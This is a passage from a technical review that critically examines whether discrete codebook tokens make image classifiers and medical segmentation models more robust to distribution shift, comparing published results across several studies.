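It is less certain that this makes the model rely on shape. Ten bits are enough to identify any one of 1,000 classes, so a small codebook does not by itself prevent a single token from revealing the label. Mao and colleagues' training prevents this because their encoder learns to reconstruct images without labels, so nothing pushes the codewords to line up with classes. Training a codebook jointly with a classifier, deep inside a network, does encourage that alignment, so the argument carries over poorly from input tokens to inner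 features. The argument is also weaker for Mao and colleagues' full model, which combines each discrete token with a small continuous one to recover lost detail.

Higher accuracy on sketches would fit this explanation, but also several others. Three other tests would give more specific evidence. If the discrete model relies more on the arrangement of patches, scrambling their order should reduce its accuracy more than a continuous model's. When an image combines one object's shape with another's texture, the discrete model should also classify it by shape more often. Finally, continuous tokens that carry equally little information, because of added noise or very short vectors, should produce a similar gain. If they do not, the benefit comes from something other than the shortage of information, such as the extra encoder and its separate training.

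### Familiar symbols in new combinations

Liu and colleagues add a hypothesis about models with several interacting parts, such as a graph network with one node per object. The parts normally exchange continuous vectors. In an unfamiliar situation, a part may receive a vector unlike any in its training and respond unpredictably. If all parts share one codebook, each segment of every message is a codeword from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues compare this to human language, where people with different ideas of a cat can still use the same word. They expect that a model could then reuse its codewords in new situations, or even swap one part for another.

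This idea depends on having several discretisation heads. Suppose the model trained on red circles and blue squares, then tested on blue circles, has one head that encodes colour and another that encodes shape. A blue circle produces a familiar codeword in each head, and only the combination is new. With a single head, the model may learn one codeword for "red circle" and one for "blue square". A blue circle must then be assigned to one of these, so the model loses information it needs about either colour or shape.

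The training loss does not make the heads divide along these lines. When colour and shape always occur together in training, a head that mixes them does not increase the loss. Even if the heads do separate them, the layers that receive the message have been trained on only two of the four possible pairs and may respond to the other two in any way. The problem is underspecified, in Mucsányi and colleagues' sense. A shared codebook supplies part of the missing assumption by restricting each head to familiar symbols, but it does not ensure that the symbols stand for the right things. Liu and colleagues expect a benefit only where the parts of a model specialise and communication between them matters to the task, and they warn that quantisation can make the model less expressive.

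To test the hypothesis, researchers would need a test set of combinations that are absent from training but whose elements all appear in it. They would also need to check that codewords correspond to elements such as colour or shape, and that new combinations produce new arrangements of codewords that each head has already used. A comparison with separate codebooks of the same size for each head would show whether sharing matters, and a comparison with a continuous channel of similar capacity would show whether discreteness matters. Better accuracy on longer sequences or different numbers of objects is weaker evidence, because noise absorption or smaller capacity could also explain the improvement.

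## What happens when an image classifier reads discrete tokens?

Mao and colleagues ran the experiment that first linked discrete tokens to robustness, and the argument about global structure is based on the same experiment. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet with codewords as input and tested them on seven shifted versions of the dataset. The tokens raised accuracy by up to 12 points when an image's texture had changed but its shape had not, and lowered accuracy on some other kinds of shift.

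### From patches to codewords

A standard vision transformer makes each token by multiplying the pixel values of a 16 × 16 patch by a learned matrix. Mao and colleagues call the result a pixel token. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks where the patch is in the image, and passes the sequence of tokens to its attention layers.

Mao and colleagues change only how a patch becomes a vector. A separate encoder assigns each patch to one of 1,024 codewords, and the transformer receives that codeword's 256-dimensional vector. In the "discrete only" version, this vector replaces the pixel token. The full version concatenates it with a small pixel token, which worked best of the four ways tested to combine the two.

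Training has two stages. The encoder first learns to reconstruct the training images, without labels, as part of a VQ-GAN, which is a VQ-VAE with two extra losses. One loss comes from a second network that learns to tell reconstructions from real images, and the other compares images by their features instead of pixel by pixel. The encoder is then frozen, and the transformer learns to classify from scratch. No gradient has to pass through the lookup, so this stage does not need the straight-through estimator. Training still updates the 1,024 vectors, much as a language model learns a vector for each word, but the assignment of patches to codewords stays fixed.

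Mao and colleagues derive both stages from a single objective. For an image x, its label y and its codewords z, they maximise the right-hand side of

log p(x, y) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL[q(z | x) ‖ p(y | x, z) p(z)]

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's choice of codewords, p(x | z) is the decoder, p(y | x, z) is the transformer and p(z) is uniform over codewords. E is the average over the encoder's choices, and KL measures how much two distributions differ. The first stage trains the encoder and decoder. Once these are fixed, only E[log p(y | x, z)] can change, and raising it is ordinary classifier training. The derivation explains why the stages fit together, but it gives no reason to expect robustness, because x and y always come from the training distribution.

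The baseline and the discrete models share their training data, batch size, learning-rate schedule and augmentation (random changes to the training images). Mao and colleagues therefore credit the whole improvement to the discrete representation, which goes a little too far because the new model also gains a second, separately trained network. But adding just any network in front of the transformer is clearly not enough, since a hybrid that feeds it features from a ResNet-50 scored 33.03% on ImageNet-R, below the plain Base model's 38.15%. Mao and colleagues also varied the codebook size and tried continuous features, which bears more directly on what the codebook adds.

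### Where tokens help and where they hurt

These results are for the Base-size transformer (ViT-B) trained on ImageNet. All figures are accuracies in per cent except the last row, where lower is better.

| Test set | Pixels only | Discrete only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.73 | 78.67 | 79.48 |
| ImageNet-R | 38.15 | 48.82 | 44.77 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 10.39 | 22.19 | 19.38 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.60 | 39.10 | 34.59 |
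| ObjectNet | 28.71 | 30.27 | 30.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 67.34 | 66.52 | 68.05 |
| ImageNet-A | 16.92 | 14.77 | 17.20 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 53.51 | 55.21 | 46.22 |

When the classifier reads only discrete tokens, its accuracy rises by 10 to 12 points on renditions, stylised images and sketches, all of which alter texture. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs barely changes, so the gains cannot be explained by a general improvement in the classifier.

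The losses on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2 are consistent with the same explanation. Both test sets consist of ordinary photographs, in which texture is still a useful clue, and a model without it does slightly worse. Adding the small pixel token turns these losses into small gains, but the model then does about 3 to 4.5 points worse on the three test sets that alter texture.

On corrupted images, by contrast, neither pixels nor codewords alone do especially well, but using both cuts the mCE by more than 7 points. Perhaps the two fail on different corruptions, so the transformer can rely on whichever is still intact. Comparing the errors for each of the 15 corruptions would test this.

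On ImageNet-C, the discrete-only model is 1.7 points worse than the pixel model, and the gap is nearly 5 points in the Small transformer (ViT-S). This fits poorly with the idea that discrete tokens absorb noise. Mao and colleagues describe the tokens as invariant under small perturbations, but if most codewords stayed the same under ImageNet-C's corruptions, the discrete-only model should beat the pixel model.

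*Tokenize Image as a Set* (2025) comes closer to testing this directly. It adds Gaussian noise to images and measures the share of tokens that stay the same. The share falls as the noise grows for every tokeniser in the comparison, including VQ-GAN, the type that Mao and colleagues use. The tokens are therefore only partly invariant, even to random noise. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that deliberate attacks can also change the tokens.

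The other models in the study follow roughly the same pattern:

- In the Tiny transformer, codewords alone improve every score, including ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which goes from 58.75% to 61.74%.
- In the Small transformer, they lower ImageNet accuracy from 75.21% to 72.42% and ImageNet-A from 10.39% to 7.52%. With both inputs, every score beats the baseline.
- MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with simpler layers, gains 5.6 points on ImageNet-R with both inputs and cuts its mCE from 81.11 to 72.06. On ImageNet-A it slips from 5.20% to 4.84%.

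The MLP-Mixer result suggests that attention is not essential to the benefit.

### How much does augmentation already do?

Mao and colleagues trained the Base model under two recipes, the original one and a newer one with stronger augmentation and regularisation. Setting the results side by side separates the contribution of the recipe from that of the tokens:

| Input and recipe | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | mCE |
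|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, original recipe | 24.56 | 14.34 | 88.72 |
| Codewords, original recipe | 34.61 | 23.66 | 74.82 |
| Pixels, stronger recipe | 38.15 | 28.60 | 53.51 |
| Codewords, stronger recipe | 48.82 | 39.10 | 55.21 |

On renditions, the stronger augmentation alone adds 13.6 points, codewords alone add 10.1, and the two together add 24.3. The gains are roughly additive on sketches too, so codewords seem to supply something that this augmentation does not.

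On corruptions, the gains from the recipe and from codewords do not add up in this way. The recipe alone cuts the mCE by 35.2 points, codewords alone by 13.9, and the two together by 33.5. This is probably because the random distortions used in training resemble the corruptions in the test, so codewords offer little further benefit to a model trained with the recipe. Part of the recipe's effect also comes from higher accuracy on clean images.

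Someone who only wants better results on corrupted images should therefore start with augmentation. Codewords still help there as an addition to pixels.

### More training data

A second set of models was trained first on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger and has many more classes, and then on ImageNet at 384 × 384 pixels. These models used a codebook with 8,192 entries.

| Test set | Pixels only | Discrete only | Both |
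|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 84.20 | 83.40 | 84.43 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.23 | 55.26 | 54.64 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 13.59 | 19.69 | 18.05 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 37.83 | 44.72 | 41.91 |
| ObjectNet | 44.30 | 43.92 | 44.61 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74.54 | 72.68 | 75.17 |
| ImageNet-A | 46.59 | 36.64 | 44.97 |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 49.62 | 45.86 | 38.74 |

On ImageNet-A, using codewords alone now lowers accuracy by almost 10 points, and even the full model scores 44.97%, below the pixel baseline's 46.59%. Mao and colleagues' claim that their model improves on the baseline across all robustness benchmarks is therefore wrong for this result. They also list a 512 × 512 version that reaches 52.64%, but give no pixel baseline at that resolution. Resolution matters a good deal on this test. Going from the standard size to 384 × 384 raised the accuracy of the pixel model trained only on ImageNet from 16.92%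 to 24.01%.

The other gains remain but are smaller. The table below shows the gain from adding codewords to pixels at 384 × 384. Negative values mean the codewords made results worse.

| Measure | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet-21K first |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| Reduction in mCE | 12.7 | 10.9 |

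Over the same step, the extra data alone raised the pixel model by 13 points on ImageNet-R and by more than 22 on ImageNet-A. More varied training data seems to provide some of the same benefit as the codewords, at least on renditions and sketches. The two columns also differ in codebook size, so the data may not explain the whole decline.

### Does the model rely on shape?

Mao and colleagues also ran two tests that bear on shape more directly than accuracy on sketches does.

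One test used images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The pixel model classified by shape in 42% of its decisions, the model with discrete tokens in 62%, and humans in 96%. The tokens close a bit more than a third of the gap between the pixel model and humans.

The other test removed the position embeddings, which leaves the transformer without information about the order of the patches. The pixel model lost only 2.8% of its ImageNet accuracy in relative terms, so it can evidently recognise most photographs without that information. The discrete-token model lost 29.2%, which would reduce an accuracy of about 79% to about 56%.

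This is good evidence that discrete tokens make the model depend more on how the patches are arranged, but arrangement includes more than an object's shape. A model that has learned that sky is usually above grass would also do worse without position embeddings, and that knowledge is of little use on a sketch with a blank background. The test with conflicting shape and texture ties the extra reliance on arrangement to the object itself.

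Neither test separates the effect of discreteness from that of having little information per token.

### A test with stored tokens

Park, Chun and colleagues (2023) came closest to an independent repeat in *SeiT*, though their aim was to shrink the ImageNet training set, which takes up 140 GB as JPEG files. They ran each image once through a frozen tokeniser, ViT-VQGAN, and kept only a 32 × 32 grid of codewords, which reduced the total to 1.36 GB. The tokeniser has 8,192 codewords, but the training images use only 391 of them, so each token carries at most 8.6 bits. They then trained the classifiers on the stored tokens alone.

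In an appendix, Park and colleagues compare three Small transformers on clean and shifted images (accuracy in per cent):

| Input | Clean | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, weak augmentation | 78.0 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 20.8 | 18.1 |
| Stored tokens | 73.5 | 60.8 | 65.3 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Pixels, strong augmentation | 79.9 | 75.1 | 73.4 | 28.8 | 29.9 |

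(For the clean accuracy of the token model, Park and colleagues print 74.0 in this comparison and 73.5 elsewhere. The percentage drops they report match 73.5.)

The token model scores about 5 points higher than the weakly augmented pixel model on both renditions and sketches, despite scoring 4.5 points lower on clean images. This result, from a different research group using a different tokeniser, agrees with Mao and colleagues' finding. However, the comparison slightly favours the token model because it was trained with more kinds of augmentation. The pixel model used random crops and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. The token model used versions of both, and also randomly swapped tokens for similar ones and added noise to the token vectors.

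In Park and colleagues' experiments, classifiers trained on tokens do worse than those trained on strongly augmented pixels in every comparison. Mao and colleagues report the opposite on the same two test sets, where their discrete-only models beat strongly augmented pixels by a wide margin. The results most likely differ because of when the images were encoded. Mao and colleagues run the encoder during training, on images that augmentation has already distorted, so their classifier benefits from both augmentation and tokens. Park and colleagues stored the tokens in advance, so they could no longer distort the underlying pixels.

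The results for Gaussian noise again do not support noise absorption. The token model loses 17.3% of its clean accuracy and the weakly augmented pixel model loses 17.1%. The paper's text describes smaller drops for tokens under both noise and blur, but its numbers show this only for blur, where the token model loses 11.2% and the pixel model 14.4%.

Park and colleagues also found that tokens do worse than pixels when classes differ in fine detail. They fine-tuned Base-size models, pretrained on ImageNet in either pixels or tokens, on datasets with many similar classes. The pixel models reached 98.0% accuracy on flowers, 91.8% on car models and 73.0% on the plant and animal species of iNaturalist 2018. The token models reached 93.5%, 79.7% and 43.1%. The training settings came from pixel models, so better ones might narrow the gap, but 30 points on iNaturalist is a large difference. A codebook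 that learns to reconstruct whole images may well give two kinds of petal or feather the same codewords.

### Encoders trained on billions of images

Image encoders that read continuous patches have since far surpassed the 2022 results. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter transformer that learns from images without labels, and evaluates it by freezing the encoder and training a single linear layer on ImageNet. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*, train encoders on 3.5 billion image-caption pairs. Their Base-size model has 0.5 billion parameters and uses 0.1 billion at a time. It classifies zero-shot, by matching an image to a description of each class, without training on ImageNet's labels.

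| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues, trained on ImageNet | 79.48 | 44.77 | 34.59 | 17.20 | 30.55 | 46.22 |
| MoE-ViE, Base size | 79.3 | 89.9 | n/a | 68.0 | 74.4 | n/a |
| Mao and colleagues, trained on ImageNet-21K first | 84.43 | 54.64 | 41.91 | 44.97 | 44.61 | 38.74 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |

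MoE-ViE and the first model in the table are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they are 45 points apart on renditions and 51 on ImageNet-A. MoE-ViE's special architecture does not explain these gaps. Zhang and colleagues also trained a plain transformer with larger patches on image-caption pairs, and it scored 73.7% on renditions despite reaching only 67.5% on ImageNet.

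These comparisons reflect differences in training data more than the effect of tokens. A collection of billions of web images almost certainly contains plenty of cartoons, toys and embroidery, so ImageNet-R is hardly a new domain for a model trained on it. A gain of 7 or 10 points from codewords matters when the training set consists of photographs and the test set of drawings, but codewords help less when the training set contains both.

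The older model still looks competitive only in its robustness to corruptions. Its mCE of 38.74 is slightly better than the 40.0 that *DINOv3* reports for Franca, a much larger self-supervised encoder with similar ImageNet accuracy (84.8%). The evaluation methods differ, so this comparison is only rough.

Nobody appears to have added discrete tokens to one of these recent encoders and rerun the benchmarks. The gains from tokens shrank between ImageNet and ImageNet-21K, which suggests that any gains on renditions and sketches would be small. Accuracy on ImageNet-A might well fall, since the tokens hurt there once the pixel model did well on that benchmark.

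### Discrete tokens in multimodal models

Interest in discrete image tokens has moved to multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in text. If an image is a sequence of codewords, a language model can process it much as it processes words. Researchers in this field worry mainly about losing detail, and have addressed this by using more bits for each patch.

Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, measure how much a language model improves when each image patch is encoded with more bits. They quantise the features of a pretrained image encoder, freeze the quantiser and let the language model learn a new vector for each codeword, which is close to Mao and colleagues' design. With one codebook of 16,384 entries, each patch gets 14 bits and the model averages 51.2 over eight benchmarks. With residual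 quantisation and eight such codebooks, each patch gets 112 bits and the average rises to 64.0. The improvement is largest for reading text in images. The OCRBench score rises from 367 to 652 out of 1,000, while the score on MMStar, a test of general understanding, rises from 40.5 to 43.1.

Quantisation error is a poor guide to these scores. Using only four of the eight residual codebooks, without the one that gives the first rough match, produces an error nine times that of the single codebook (0.246 against 0.027), yet the average score is 60.7, nearly 10 points higher. The language model receives only the list of chosen codewords, not the reconstructed feature, so the scores depend on how much information about the image that list contains.

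Residual quantisation improves little beyond eight codebooks, because each later round encodes only a small remainder. Zou and colleagues instead give every codebook its own projection of the full feature. With enough codebooks, this matches the continuous encoder. Their largest model, with 16 codebooks, is competitive with Qwen3-VL, a strong multimodal model that uses continuous features.

These benchmarks all test ordinary understanding of images and documents, so they do not measure whether the discrete model is more or less robust to distribution shift. It may not be more robust, because a 112-bit patch has more than ten times the capacity of Mao and colleagues' codewords and can keep much of the texture that theirs drop. Testing the 14-bit and 112-bit versions on sketches and stylised images would show whether robustness disappears when the tokens keep more detail.

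## What happens when the inner features of an image model are quantised?

In Mao and colleagues' design, the codewords enter the transformer at its first layer, and the encoder that picks them is trained without class labels. A codebook can also sit near the end of a network, where the features describe parts of objects and are shaped by training on the labels. Three groups have tried this, on corrupted photographs, new styles and locations, and medical scans from another hospital. All three report gains, but most are only a few points. The largest, on corrupted photographs, comes mainly from training on the same kinds of corruption that appear in the test.

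### One codebook for clean and corrupted photographs

In *Vector Quantization with Self-Attention for Quality-Independent Representation Learning*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2023) try to make a classifier's features independent of image quality. They start from ResNet-50, whose last stage represents an image as a grid of 2,048-dimensional vectors. Each training batch mixes clean photographs with photographs damaged by the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C. The model matches each vector to a codeword in a single codebook of 10,000 and concatenates the two, which worked better than replacing the vector with the codeword. It then averages over the grid and passes the result through a self-attention module to the classifier.

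Earlier methods, such as QualNet, train on clean and damaged versions of the same picture and push their features together. Yang and colleagues train without such pairs and rely on the shared codebook, which brings clean and damaged features together if both fall in the same cell.

Their justification comes from image restoration, where a standard way to remove noise is to rebuild a signal from a few entries of a dictionary. For a damaged feature z and a dictionary E, one looks for the weights α that minimise

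‖z − Eα‖² + λ‖α‖₀

where ‖α‖₀ counts the weights that are not zero. If exactly one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the second term is constant, and the solution is the codeword nearest to z. This is also the most probable original feature if all codewords are equally common and the damage adds Gaussian noise of equal spread in every direction.

Real corruptions probably do not act like noise that averages to zero, because each seems to push features in its own direction. When Yang and colleagues plot features from images with the same label, those from frosted, blurred and clean images form separate groups. The groups lie closer together with the codebook, but such plots do not show how many codewords stay the same under a corruption.

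The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for mCE, where lower is better. URIE is a module that enhances damaged images before classification. Every model except the standard ResNet-50 was trained on the 15 corruptions.

| Model | mCE | Clean | 15 training corruptions | 4 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 39.1 | 46.7 |
| URIE | 55.7 | 73.8 | 55.1 | 56.5 |
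| QualNet | 50.3 | 75.4 | 61.1 | 58.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | 43.1 | 76.6 | 65.6 | 60.2 |

Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on the corrupted images, without a codebook, lowers its mCE from 76.7 to 53.7, about two thirds of the total improvement. The codebook and the self-attention module together account for the remaining 10.6 points, part of which reflects a rise in accuracy on clean images from 73.1% to 76.6%. The full model also has 58 million parameters, compared with 25 million for the baseline. The codebook holds about 20 million parameters but adds almost no computation.

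With a larger network, ResNeXt-101, the lead over QualNet shrinks from 7.2 points of mCE to 4.7 (37.9 against 42.6).

### Corruptions the model has not seen

The model trained on the 15 corruptions used to calculate the mCE, so its score of 43.1 is little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar damage. On the other four corruptions, which are a better test, its accuracy is 60.2%, compared with 65.6% on the familiar ones. These figures understate the difference because the unfamiliar corruptions are milder. The standard ResNet-50 scores 7.6 points higher on them than on the familiar ones. The model's gain over the standard ResNet-50 is 26.5 points on familiar corruptions and 13.5 on unfamiliar ones, and its lead over QualNet falls from 4.5 points to 2.1.

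The average hides large differences between the four:

| Corruption | Standard ResNet-50 | DeepAugment | QualNet | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 35.5 | 61.1 | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 49.2 | 52.1 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| Spatter | 41.9 | 53.8 | 54.0 | 55.7 |
| Saturation | 60.2 | 61.5 | 62.3 | 62.8 |

Speckle noise accounts for most of the gain over the standard model. Its similarity to the three other kinds of noise used in training does not fully explain this, because training also included four kinds of blur, yet accuracy on Gaussian blur rises by only 4.9 points. The codebook's contribution to these results is also unclear. Comparison with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the same corruptions without a codebook would settle this, but Yang and colleagues report only clean accuracy and mCE for that model.

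In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues leave all corrupted images out of training. They add their module to a standard ResNet-50 and to one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. DeepAugment uses a neural network to generate altered training images, and AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of an image.

| Training | Clean | mCE | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 76.7 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
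| Standard, with codebook module | 76.6 | 71.1 | 38.6 | 3.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.5 | 46.8 | 3.9 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix, with codebook module | 77.4 | 48.7 | 49.3 | 5.9 |

Without corrupted training images, the module lowers the mCE by 5.6 points, while the two augmentation methods lower it by 23.2. When combined with the augmentation, the module lowers the mCE by a further 4.8 points and adds 2.5 points on ImageNet-R, about the same as it adds to the standard model.

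ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, so the standard model scores 0.0% by construction, and almost any change to it will classify a few of them correctly. The rise to 3.7% is therefore less informative than the gain of 2 points over the augmented model.

On ImageNet-R, Mao and colleagues gained between 6 and 11 points by using codewords at the input of a Base-size transformer trained on ImageNet. The networks differ too much for a strict comparison, but it makes sense that a deep codebook would help less. By the last stage, the network has already mixed texture and shape into the same features, and Yang and colleagues' classifier still receives those features alongside the codewords.

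### New styles and new places

A stricter design passes only the codewords to the classifier. Long and colleagues, whose theorem about domain gaps is discussed above, use a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to turn an image into a 7 × 7 grid of features, then replace each feature with one of 256 codewords. At 8 bits per codeword, the classifier receives at most 392 bits about an image.

The model builds on FACT, a domain generalisation method that varies the training images through their Fourier transforms. The main network learns to predict the correct labels and to match the predictions of a teacher, a copy of the network whose weights are a slow moving average of the main network's weights. Only the main network and the codebook remain in use after training.

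Long and colleagues test the model on PACS, TerraIncognita and VLCS. TerraIncognita has 24,330 photographs of ten kinds of wild animal at four locations, and VLCS combines 10,729 images in five classes from four older collections. For each dataset, they train on three domains and test on the fourth. They select models by accuracy on held-out images from the training domains, which avoids tuning on the test domain.

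| Dataset | FACT | Long and colleagues | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 83.07 | 84.47 | 1.40 |
| TerraIncognita | 43.87 | 46.63 | 2.76 |
| VLCS | 77.00 | 78.36 | 1.36 |

The variation they report for their own scores is about 0.2 points, so the gains are probably not just noise. They are much smaller than the improvements of 9.6%, 6.4% and 2.3% that Long and colleagues announce. Those figures are relative, and they use different points of comparison:

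- The 9.6% concerns only the sketches in PACS, where accuracy is 82.62%, compared with 75.38% for a method called iDAG. The difference is 7.2 points. Another method in the same comparison, SAM, had already reached 79.33%, which leaves a lead of 3.3 points. On the average over all four domains, the lead over iDAG is 1.3 points.
- The 6.4% is the gain over FACT on TerraIncognita, although the printed scores give 6.3%.
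- The 2.3% on VLCS fits a comparison with SWAD, which scored 76.60%. Compared with FACT, the best earlier method on that dataset, the relative gain is 1.8%.

The averages obscure differences between domains. On PACS, accuracy is higher than FACT's by 4.1 points on sketches and 3.4 on cartoons, but lower by 1.3 on art paintings and 0.5 on photographs. This resembles the pattern in Mao and colleagues' experiments, where codewords helped most when an image lacked its usual texture. On TerraIncognita, accuracy rises by 3 to 5 points at three locations and falls by 1.3 at the fourth. These images are all photographs, so a switch from texture to shape is a less natural explanation there.

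### What the codebook adds to this model

To separate the parts of the codebook's training, Long and colleagues switch them on one at a time and measure average accuracy on PACS:

| Commitment loss | How the codewords learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | They do not | 81.71 |
| Yes | They do not | 82.42 |
| No | Gradient descent | 82.40 |
| Yes | Gradient descent | 82.83 |
| No | Moving average | 83.44 |
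| Yes | Moving average | 84.48 |

In the ablation, the full model gains 2.8 points over the starting point, twice its gain over FACT. The starting point is 1.4 points below FACT, even though the model builds on that method, so about half of the 2.8 points only bring the model back to FACT's level.

With the commitment loss alone, the codewords remain fixed random vectors, and the encoder learns to stay close to them. Accuracy still rises by 0.7 points, so some of the benefit may come from constraining the encoder, whether or not the codewords have learned anything about the images.

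The moving average beats gradient descent by 1.7 points when both use the commitment loss. Long and colleagues attribute this to a more robust codebook. But Łańcucki and colleagues showed that the moving average is closely related to gradient descent with a particular learning rate, so a better-tuned learning rate might close much of the gap.

The lead over other methods is also smaller with stronger encoders. With ResNet-50, the model reaches 87.29% on PACS, compared with 87.18% for the competing method SETA. With the small vision transformer DeiT-S, it reaches 87.1%, compared with 86.7% for the best competitor. Other methods can therefore reach nearly the same accuracy without a codebook, but because the rival methods differ between comparisons, these results do not show directly how the codebook's own contribution changes.

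Long and colleagues also look at what the codewords stand for. In their example pictures, codeword 138 marks the ears and foreheads of dogs in several styles, and codewords 92 and 135 mark dogs' faces. If this holds generally, it would rule out the failure in which photographs of horses share a codeword with sketches of dogs, but a few pictures are not enough to show that it does.

### Scans from another hospital

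In segmentation, a model labels every pixel of an image, for example as prostate or background. The usual network for medical images is the U-Net. Its encoder shrinks the image to a small grid of features, called the bottleneck, and its decoder expands this grid into a full-size map of labels. Skip connections copy finer features from each stage of the encoder straight to the decoder.

In *Vector Quantisation for Robust Segmentation*, Santhirasekaram, Kori and colleagues (2022) insert a codebook of 1,024 codewords at the bottleneck and call the result VQ-UNet. They expect it to suit anatomy in particular, because organs vary only within limits and a codebook can act as a kind of atlas of their possible shapes.

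The models are trained on images from one source and tested on images from another. The chest X-rays come from two collections, NIH in the United States and JSRT in Japan. The prostate MRI scans come from hospitals in Boston and Nijmegen, which used scanners with different field strengths and receiving coils. The measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. A perfect prediction scores 1.

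| Trained on | Tested on | U-Net | VQ-UNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSRT | JSRT | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| JSRT | NIH | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| NIH | NIH | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| NIH | JSRT | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Boston | Boston | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Boston | Nijmegen | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Nijmegen | Nijmegen | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Nijmegen | Boston | 0.62 | 0.71 |

(The text of the paper assigns the scores of 0.82 and 0.85 to the shift from JSRT to NIH, the opposite direction from its table.)

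VQ-UNet does better than the U-Net on every shifted test, but the size of the benefit varies. Moving from Nijmegen to Boston lowers the U-Net's score by 0.20 and VQ-UNet's by only 0.11. In the other direction, the drops are 0.25 and 0.23, so the codebook prevents very little of the loss. Each prostate model was trained on 24 scans from a single random split, and a different split could change these numbers noticeably.

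### Is the codebook incomplete?

Santhirasekaram and colleagues attribute the remaining drop to an incomplete codebook. In their theory, a complete codebook has a codeword for every anatomical feature that can occur, with the codewords spread evenly over a sphere. Anything between two codewords is then only a disturbance, which the lookup removes. Disturbances are harmless up to size r, half the average distance from a codeword to its nearest neighbour. For a feature that sits exactly on its codeword, r corresponds to the margin derived earlier.

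Santhirasekaram and colleagues then check whether the trained codebooks fit the theory. For the five sets of images, r averages between 0.001 and 0.015, with standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.021. The standard deviation exceeds the mean in every set, so the codewords are far from evenly spread. They conclude that features from the new hospital probably fall in regions that the codebook does not cover.

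This is plausible, but they do not measure how far those features lie from the codewords. Uneven spacing is also weak evidence that something is missing. A very small r means that many codewords have a near-duplicate, and switching between near-duplicates hardly changes the output. Another explanation is that the skip connections carry unquantised features to the decoder, so if a new scanner changes brightness and contrast, those changes still reach it. Santhirasekaram and colleagues note that the skip connections leave the decoder partly exposed to disturbances, but add that this may help when the codebook is incomplete. Testing VQ-UNet with quantised skip connections, or with none, would help separate the two explanations.

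Noise affects the model much less than a change of hospital does. Santhirasekaram and colleagues add three kinds of noise to the images, at levels up to 30%, and measure how much the bottleneck features vary over 100 random draws. The average variance is between 0.43 and 0.56 in the U-Net and never above 0.0003 in VQ-UNet. But variance depends on the scale of the features, and VQ-UNet's codewords lie very close together, so the true difference may be smaller. The share of codewords that stay the same would be a clearer measure.

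The final segmentations differ far less than the features do. With 30% Gaussian noise, the U-Net's Dice score falls from 0.77 to 0.75 on abdominal CT scans and from 0.80 to 0.77 on prostate scans. VQ-UNet's score falls from 0.80 to 0.79 on the abdominal scans and from 0.82 to 0.80 on the prostate scans. The codebook may well absorb this noise, but the ordinary U-Net is almost as robust to it.

### A conflicting result and later segmentation models

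Santhirasekaram and colleagues had found a gain of 3 points on abdominal scans, but a second group got a much worse result from the same kind of model. In *SynergyNet*, Gorade, Mittal and colleagues (2024) built their own VQ-UNet and tested it on abdominal CT scans without any deliberate distribution shift. Its average Dice score was 63.4%, compared with 74.7% for a U-Net. The gap was small for the liver (89.9% against 93.7%) but large for the pancreas (34.0% against 56.9%), which is smaller and harder to outline.

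The two studies differ in several ways. Gorade and colleagues used two-dimensional images and trained all models with the same settings, which may not have suited the quantised model. They do not report how many codewords that model used, so codebook collapse could be part of the problem. Their own model, which combines continuous and quantised features, reached 79.7%. At the least, a codebook at the bottleneck can remove fine detail that a segmentation model needs, and any gain under distribution shift has to outweigh that loss.

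The group behind VQ-UNet went on to add more knowledge of anatomy. *Topology Preserving Compositionality for Robust Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) treats each codeword as a piece of a shape. Extra losses discourage the pieces from overlapping and penalise an assembled organ that has the wrong number of parts or holes. In the tests, each model trains on scans from one scanner type or hospital and then segments scans from the others. The table gives Dice scores without and with the added method:

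| Network | Heart, without | Heart, with | Prostate, without | Prostate, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| nnU-Net | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Swin-UNETR | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

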